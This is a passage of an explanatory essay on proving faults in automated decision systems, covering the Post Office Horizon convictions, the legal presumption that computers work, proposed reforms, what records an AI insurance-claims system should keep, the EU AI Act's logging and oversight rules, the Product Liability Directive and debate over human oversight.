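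The insurer could divide the work so that she signs only for claims she has time to check properly. For example, it could give her half an hour for each of the month's 200 largest claims, which would take 100 of her 160 hours and leave four and a half minutes for each of the other 800. If she misses a plumber's note in one of the 200, the family can fairly ask her why. The letters for the other 800 should carry the name of the manager who decided that four and a half minutes was enough.

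## How failures are investigated and proved

The burden of proof is the duty to show that a disputed claim is true, and whoever has it loses if the evidence is inconclusive. English law divides this burden when the claims assessor refuses to pay for a flooded kitchen on the grounds that the leak was slow. The family has to show that water damaged the kitchen while the policy was in force. The insurer then has to show that an exclusion applies, in this case by proving that the leak was slow.

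The family have only the broken pipe and the plumber. The insurer has the file and the system's proposal, and only the supplier knows how many other insurers have complained about burst pipes. If a judge assumes that the system was working, its report of a slow leak may be enough for the insurer to win unless the family can find a fault in a system they have never seen.

### The Post Office Horizon case

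Hundreds of British subpostmasters, the self-employed people who run local post office branches, often in village shops, were in this position. From 1999 the Post Office had them keep their accounts on Horizon, a Fujitsu computer system that calculated how much cash and stock a branch should have. If a subpostmaster counted less, the Post Office usually demanded that she pay the difference.

Jo Hamilton, who ran a village shop in Hampshire, rang the helpline about a shortfall of about £2,000. She followed the instructions and the shortfall doubled. Subpostmasters couldn't trace a shortfall to its source because they had no access to Horizon's underlying data. Helpline staff told many callers that nobody else was having problems. A subpostmaster who couldn't find the missing money could pay it herself, or sign accounts that didn't match the till so that she could open the next morning. Signing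 exposed her to a charge of false accounting. Hamilton pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge.

According to PLC Magazine's *Technology In Disputes* (2025), courts reportedly convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015 on evidence from Horizon. The previous 11 years had 90 convictions, mostly after Horizon first came into use in 1996. The average rose from about eight a year to more than 50. The Post Office, which brought most of the cases itself, could take the increase to mean that Horizon was exposing thefts that paper accounts had missed, and a jury trying one subpostmaster had no reason to consider the total.

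Lee Castleton, a subpostmaster in Yorkshire, disputed a shortfall of about £25,000 and rang for help dozens of times. The Post Office sued him. In 2007 a judge held that because Castleton had signed the accounts, he had to prove them wrong. He had no lawyer and no access to Fujitsu's records, and he lost. He had to pay the Post Office's legal costs of about £321,000, which bankrupted him.

Seema Misra's lawyers asked for information about Horizon's faults before her trial for theft in 2010. That year, Fujitsu and Post Office staff had discussed a fault that affected the accounts of dozens of branches. They warned in their notes that it could affect current court cases if branches learned of it. The jury heard nothing about it and convicted her. Lord Arbuthnot, a Conservative peer who has long campaigned for the subpostmasters, told Parliament that she went to prison eight weeks pregnant,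 on her son's tenth birthday (Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill* (2026)).

In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that a Fujitsu engineer had given expert evidence without mentioning faults he knew about. Lawyers for the convicted subpostmasters first saw this advice in 2020.

#### How subpostmasters proved the faults

The subpostmasters succeeded when they sued together. In a case led by the former subpostmaster Alan Bates, 555 claimants obtained Fujitsu's log of known errors and thousands of its internal fault reports. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser found that the original version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its faults had caused false shortfalls. He also found that Fujitsu's staff could change branch accounts remotely, which the Post Office had denied for years.

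To prove their case, the 555 claimants needed the supplier's records of what had gone wrong across all Post Office branches, which no single subpostmaster could have compiled. They didn't have to rework each set of accounts, but getting and analysing the records was expensive. The Post Office settled for £57.75 million, and legal and funding costs took about £46 million of it.

In 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions. It held that by insisting Horizon was reliable, the Post Office had effectively made defendants prove that no money was missing. Hundreds of other defendants would still have had to appeal individually, but a television drama in January 2024 caused a public outcry, and that May Parliament passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act. The Act overturned around 900 convictions at once, according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office chair defends ‘inappropriate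 and harmful’ position on Capture appeals*.

### The presumption that a computer was working

When the Post Office began using Horizon, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 restricted the use of computer evidence under English law. A party relying on a computer-produced document as evidence of a fact, such as the prosecution, had to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly, or that any fault was too minor to affect the document.

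The Law Commission, which advises on reforming the law in England and Wales, recommended repeal in 1997. It thought most computer errors were either obvious or caused by data entry mistakes, and that certifying increasingly complex systems was becoming impractical. Lord Arbuthnot says the Post Office also asked for the repeal, to make its prosecutions easier. Parliament approved the repeal in 1999, and it took effect in 2000.

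Since then, courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence that it wasn't. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it was working. But Computer Weekly points out that she is unlikely to have the evidence to show this without access to the system.

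#### Rare faults and false accusations

Computers usually work, which makes the presumption seem reasonable, but a particular accusation can still be doubtful. Suppose 10,000 branches each submit accounts once a month, or 120,000 accounts a year. The software creates a serious false shortfall in one account in 2,000, and subpostmasters steal money in one in 6,000. The software gets 99.95% of accounts right, but it still produces 60 false shortfalls a year, while theft causes only 20 real ones. Three out of four people with a shortfall are therefore innocent.

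These figures are invented, but in 2019 the Post Office's expert did argue that faults were so rare that they could explain only a tiny part of the claimants' losses. Fraser rejected this. The 555 claimants were not a random sample of subpostmasters; they had come forward because they had shortfalls they couldn't explain.

The same reasoning applies when a family complains to the assessor's insurer. Of her 1,000 letters a month, 20 are wrong. If half of the families with wrong letters complain, and 1% of the other 980 families do, about ten complaints will be justified and about ten will not. Although the system is right 98% of the time, about half of the complaints are justified, so its overall accuracy is not a good reason to dismiss one.

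#### Arguments about reversing the presumption

The main argument for making the prosecution prove that a system works is that the prosecution can get the evidence more easily. PLC Magazine notes that the party challenging a computer's output often knows the least about it. Another argument is that the Law Commission was wrong to think errors are easy to spot, because a false shortfall in Horizon looked exactly like a theft. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* argues that the Commission ignored expert advice and relied on sources it had misunderstood or misrepresented.

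Critics of a reversal worry about how much computer evidence it would affect. Baroness Levitt, a justice minister and former judge, told the Lords in February 2026 that restoring section 69 could bring the criminal courts to a standstill, because it would cover text messages, emails, doctors' records and printouts from the police national computer. Earlier ministers had made a similar argument. Earlier in the debate, Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, had answered those ministers by saying that if computer evidence is everywhere, it is more important not to put it above the law.

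It is also unclear how much the presumption contributed to the Horizon convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* notes that nobody is known to have cited the presumption in a case against a subpostmaster. In the Ministry of Justice's *Use of computer evidence in court to be interrogated*, the government blames deliberate failures to investigate and disclose evidence, and says changing the presumption would not stop people from misleading a court. Still, judges and lawyers could have assumed, without citing a rule, that Horizon worked. The ministry also accepts that a change could help defendants question computer evidence.

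Section 69 was also easier to satisfy than it sounds. In *R v Shephard* (1993), the House of Lords decided that a store detective familiar with a shop's tills could vouch for the computer behind them. A Post Office employee could probably have done the same for Horizon. Lord Beamish, a Labour peer, described a postmistress in Northumberland whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. She received the letter overturning her conviction in February 2026.

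Restoring the old rule might therefore produce more witnesses who say that the system seemed fine. A group of lawyers and computer scientists led by the barrister Paul Marshall made a better proposal, introduced in IALS's *Recommendations for the probity of computer evidence* (2020). The party relying on a system would first have to disclose the system's known faults, its updates and any audits. If these gave reason for doubt, that party would have to prove that the faults hadn't affected the evidence. In the Misra case, this would have required the Post Office to hand over the kind of record that won Bates's case nine years later.

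### Reform since 2025

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested limiting any change to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or AI output, and excluding what a device merely records, such as photographs and text messages. It also wanted to exclude breathalyser readings, although a breathalyser calculates its result. The line between recording and generating is hard to draw. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, proposed a separate category of software-generated evidence with grades for different types of system.

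By February 2026 the government had not announced a change. Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer and lawyer, proposed an amendment to the Victims and Courts Bill that would have restored section 69. Levitt accepted that defendants found it extremely difficult to prove a fault, but thought the amendment too broad. She could see a much stronger case for a rule limited to convictions that rest solely or mainly on computer evidence.

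On 10 March, Chakrabarti proposed a narrower version, recorded in Hansard's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026). It would have abolished the presumption but let courts admit computer evidence that nobody challenged or could reasonably challenge. Courts would have had to be reasonably satisfied that any other computer evidence was reliable. This largely answers the worry about text messages, since defendants seldom dispute that a phone recorded the messages correctly.

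Lord Arbuthnot got the impression from a meeting with Levitt that she intended to deal with the problem through the rules of criminal procedure instead. He said she had also written to him about stricter requirements in other countries. France requires proof that digital evidence is reliable and unaltered, and Germany requires systems to pass formal tests. Kidron asked how someone harmed by a fault could make their case without proper access to the system. Chakrabarti withdrew the amendment, saying the details of the rules would matter.

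The bill became law on 8 May (UK Parliament, 2026) without her amendment. The next procedural rules followed in June, but the explanatory note to *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, 2026) lists no change on computer evidence.

The US Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2025) has proposed a rule for machine output that a party presents without an expert witness. Output that would count as expert testimony if it came from a person would have to meet the same standard of reliability as that testimony. The output of simple scientific instruments would be exempt. The rule would stop a party from avoiding questions about its system by calling only the employee who ran it to testify.

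#### When AI selects the evidence

A duty to disclose known faults works only if somebody finds the relevant documents. In July 2026 the British government announced plans to let police use AI to sort and summarise evidence. An average fraud case contains over 4 million documents, according to the Home Office's *AI to speed up justice under major disclosure reforms*, so officers need help sorting them.

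Mondaq's *Disclosure's Black Box* warns that an AI system searching for "fraud" and "fake" could miss an innocuous-looking email that would help the defendant, because the email's significance depends on the rest of the case. The prosecutor may be unable to explain the omission because the supplier keeps details of the model secret. In a case like Horizon, the defendant might have to challenge both the system that produced the shortfall and the one that classed the fault reports as irrelevant.

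### What a record has to contain

Suppose an investigator wants to know why the assessor refused the family's claim. The table lists what she would need from the insurer and what each item could reveal.

| Record | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Input, exactly as the system received it | Whether the plumber's note was in the file |
| Model version | Whether the decision came before or after a faulty update |
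| Settings, including the insurer's instructions | Whether the insurer had told the system to treat brown stains as slow leaks |
| Sources and tools the system used | Whether it consulted an old version of the policy |
| Full output | Whether it expressed doubts that the two-line reason left out |
| What the assessor saw | Whether those doubts appeared on her screen |
| What she changed | Whether she had altered the amount or the reason |
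| How long she took | Whether she had time to read the file |

The insurer has to save all this when it makes the decision, because the supplier may later change or withdraw the model. It also has to be willing to examine the records. Fujitsu kept detailed data on what happened in each branch, but its contract limited how many times a year the Post Office could request that data without paying extra. The Post Office sometimes prosecuted people without obtaining the data.

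Missing records cause even more trouble decades later. Before Horizon, some Post Office branches used a program called Capture. When Lord Beamish first raised doubts about Capture, the Post Office had no information about it, and campaigners needed former users' help to work out how it operated (Hansard). Computer Weekly reported in May 2026 that the Post Office was nevertheless contesting three appeals against convictions based on Capture or another early system. A review body was considering about 30 more cases.

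The investigator needs the supplier's list of known faults, updates and complaints as well as a complete record of the decision. A complete record of one decision would not have been enough for Bates and the other claimants, who also needed Fujitsu's error log. Without the supplier's list, the investigator might find that the system overlooked the plumber's note but not know whether this had happened before.

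#### Testing what caused the refusal

With a good record and a preserved copy of the model, the investigator can test the model as well as read the record. She could run the family's file 100 times, because results may differ between runs. Suppose the system refuses the claim 85 times. She then moves the plumber's note from the last page to the first, changes nothing else and runs the file another 100 times. If the system now refuses the claim only 10 times, it probably gives too little weight to the end of a long file.

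That result helps other families too, since the insurer can look for other refused claims with important documents on the last page. The investigator could test a suspicion about postcodes the same way, by changing only the postcode. She can't run either test if the supplier has deleted the model, even if the insurer kept all the family's documents.

### What a full record cannot show

Tests like these show which changes affect the answer, but they don't explain why the model works that way. OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had no satisfying explanation for some of its agents' behaviour. An investigator at an insurer will usually know much less about the model than the company that built it.

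The record is also weak evidence of what the assessor was thinking. If she approved the refusal after eight seconds, she can't have read a 20-page file, but if she had it open for 20 minutes, she may have studied every page or been away from her desk. The times don't show whether she understood the plumber's note or what she would have decided on her own.

Even a perfect record does not settle whether the refusal was wrong. It can show that the system received a plumber's note about a burst pipe and ignored it, but the plumber might have been mistaken. Somebody still has to examine the pipe or have another plumber do it.

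Finally, an insurer can use a detailed record unfairly. "Approved after eight seconds" looks damning beside the assessor's name, and it would make it easy to treat her as a moral crumple zone, blamed for the system's failure. The investigator should also see her target of 1,000 claims a month, how many files she had to approve that day and what happened to her pay the last time she overrode the system. A log of screen activity won't include any of this unless someone adds it.

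### The EU's rules on logs and human oversight

The European Union's AI Act requires some of these records for "high-risk" systems, such as those that help to decide who gets a job or public benefits. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people to identify risks and monitor how the system works. Articles 19 and 26 require the system's provider and the organisation that uses it to each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

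The organisation may lawfully delete the log after six months unless another law requires it to keep the record for longer, so the log may be gone if a family complains fourteen months after a decision. Article 12 of the EU AI Act also leaves most of a log's contents open. It sets a minimum list only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the times of use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. The Act doesn't expressly require a log of what the person checking a result saw or how long the check took.

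Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output, which the article calls "automation bias". For remote identification, at least two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires the organisation using a high-risk system to give its overseers the necessary training, authority and support.

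Experiments on automation bias suggest that awareness alone won't achieve much. The physicians in Qazi's trial had learned to evaluate AI output critically, but the planted errors still lowered their scores. The requirements for authority and support seem more promising. An assessor lacks both when they have ten minutes for each claim and a bonus that depends on agreement.

These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the Act's list of sensitive uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

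Even then, they won't cover every system that harms people. The list includes risk assessment and pricing for life and health insurance, but not home insurance claims, so the assessor's system would probably fall outside it. Horizon and Robodebt's averaging would too, because the Act's definition of AI excludes software that only follows rules written by people. But a model that made the same decisions about benefits as Robodebt would be high-risk.

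### The Product Liability Directive

The EU has also changed who must prove what after a product causes harm. Its new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and Article 4 makes clear that software counts as a product. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, under which the injured person must prove the defect without the help the new directive provides.

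Suppose an AI-controlled valve fails and floods a family's kitchen. Under Article 10, the family has to prove that the valve was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Article 9 lets a court order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, such as the valve's logs and test results, once the family has presented enough to make their claim plausible. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets. The court can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in a form that people can easily understand, instead of sending a million lines of data.

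The court must presume that the valve was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The family shows that the valve broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage.
- The family shows that an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage.

The directive's preamble gives an example that connects it to the AI Act. A product may break a mandatory rule if it cannot log its operation as the law requires. A manufacturer that saved money on logging could therefore find it harder to defend itself.

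If the family shows that the valve was defective and that the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage. If the technology is so complex that, even after disclosure, the family would face excessive difficulty in proving the defect or its cause, they need only show that it is likely, and the court must then presume it. According to the preamble, someone making a claim about an AI system doesn't have to explain how its particular features make proof difficult.

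The manufacturer can rebut any of these presumptions. They are close to the reverse of how English criminal law treated Horizon, although the two areas of law have different purposes. A court can reasonably make a company pay for a flooded kitchen when the cause is still somewhat uncertain, but it shouldn't imprison someone with that much uncertainty.

The directive would not help a family whose insurer wrongly refuses to pay for the flood. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the loss of personal data, but a wrong refusal or a false shortfall causes a purely financial loss. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make some other claims about AI easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025. The family would have to rely on their insurance contract and national law.

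### Green's objection to human oversight

The legal scholar Ben Green argues that rules like Article 14 can make things worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that require people to oversee algorithms. Some banned fully automated decisions, while others required officials to have discretion to override a system or to play a "meaningful" part in the decision. Green concluded from research on how people use algorithms that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. They often follow bad advice, reject good advice and fail to correct a system's biases.

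He thinks the policies therefore give false reassurance. A government can adopt an otherwise unacceptable system by promising that an official will check its decisions. When the system causes harm, the government and the supplier can blame the official who failed to stop it.

The assessor's insurer could do the same. Suppose a regulator would forbid a system that gets 10% of claims wrong from deciding them alone, but allows it if a person signs each letter. If the assessor approves everything, families get the same decisions the system would have made alone, but the insurer now has permission to send them.

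The AI Act doesn't treat human oversight as a complete safeguard. It also requires providers of high-risk systems to manage risks, use suitable data and achieve an appropriate level of accuracy. A system that fails those requirements shouldn't pass just because a person is watching it. But a regulator could still accept a weaker system because it expected the overseer to catch some errors, so somebody needs to measure how many the overseer catches.

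A person can also help correct errors after a decision is made. If the family appeals and brings a letter from the plumber, the assessor has evidence that the system didn't have. She may have 20 appeals a month instead of 1,000 proposals, so she can spend an hour on each. Green's evidence is mainly about people deciding whether to follow an algorithm's advice, and it doesn't show that they would be equally poor at hearing appeals. However, appeals help only the families who make them, and a family that doesn't know why it was refused may not appeal.

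Other defenders of oversight accept that individuals are unreliable and want institutions designed to allow for this. Johann Laux, who studies AI regulation at Oxford, argued in *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the rules should assume overseers may fail and require checks on them. An insurer, for example, could have someone else review a sample of the assessor's decisions.

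This is quite close to Green's own proposal. He wants a public agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to show with evidence that its planned form of oversight works, rather than simply remove the person and let the algorithm decide. The public could then review and reject the plan before the agency went ahead.

That would put the burden of proof on the organisation that wants to use the system, before anyone has suffered harm. It could also become a formality. The Robodebt proposal that went to Cabinet omitted the averaging, and an agency could mislead a public review in the same way. But evidence is harder to supply than a signature. Before the insurer could set a target of 1,000 claims a month, it would have to plant some wrong refusals among them and report how many the assessor caught.
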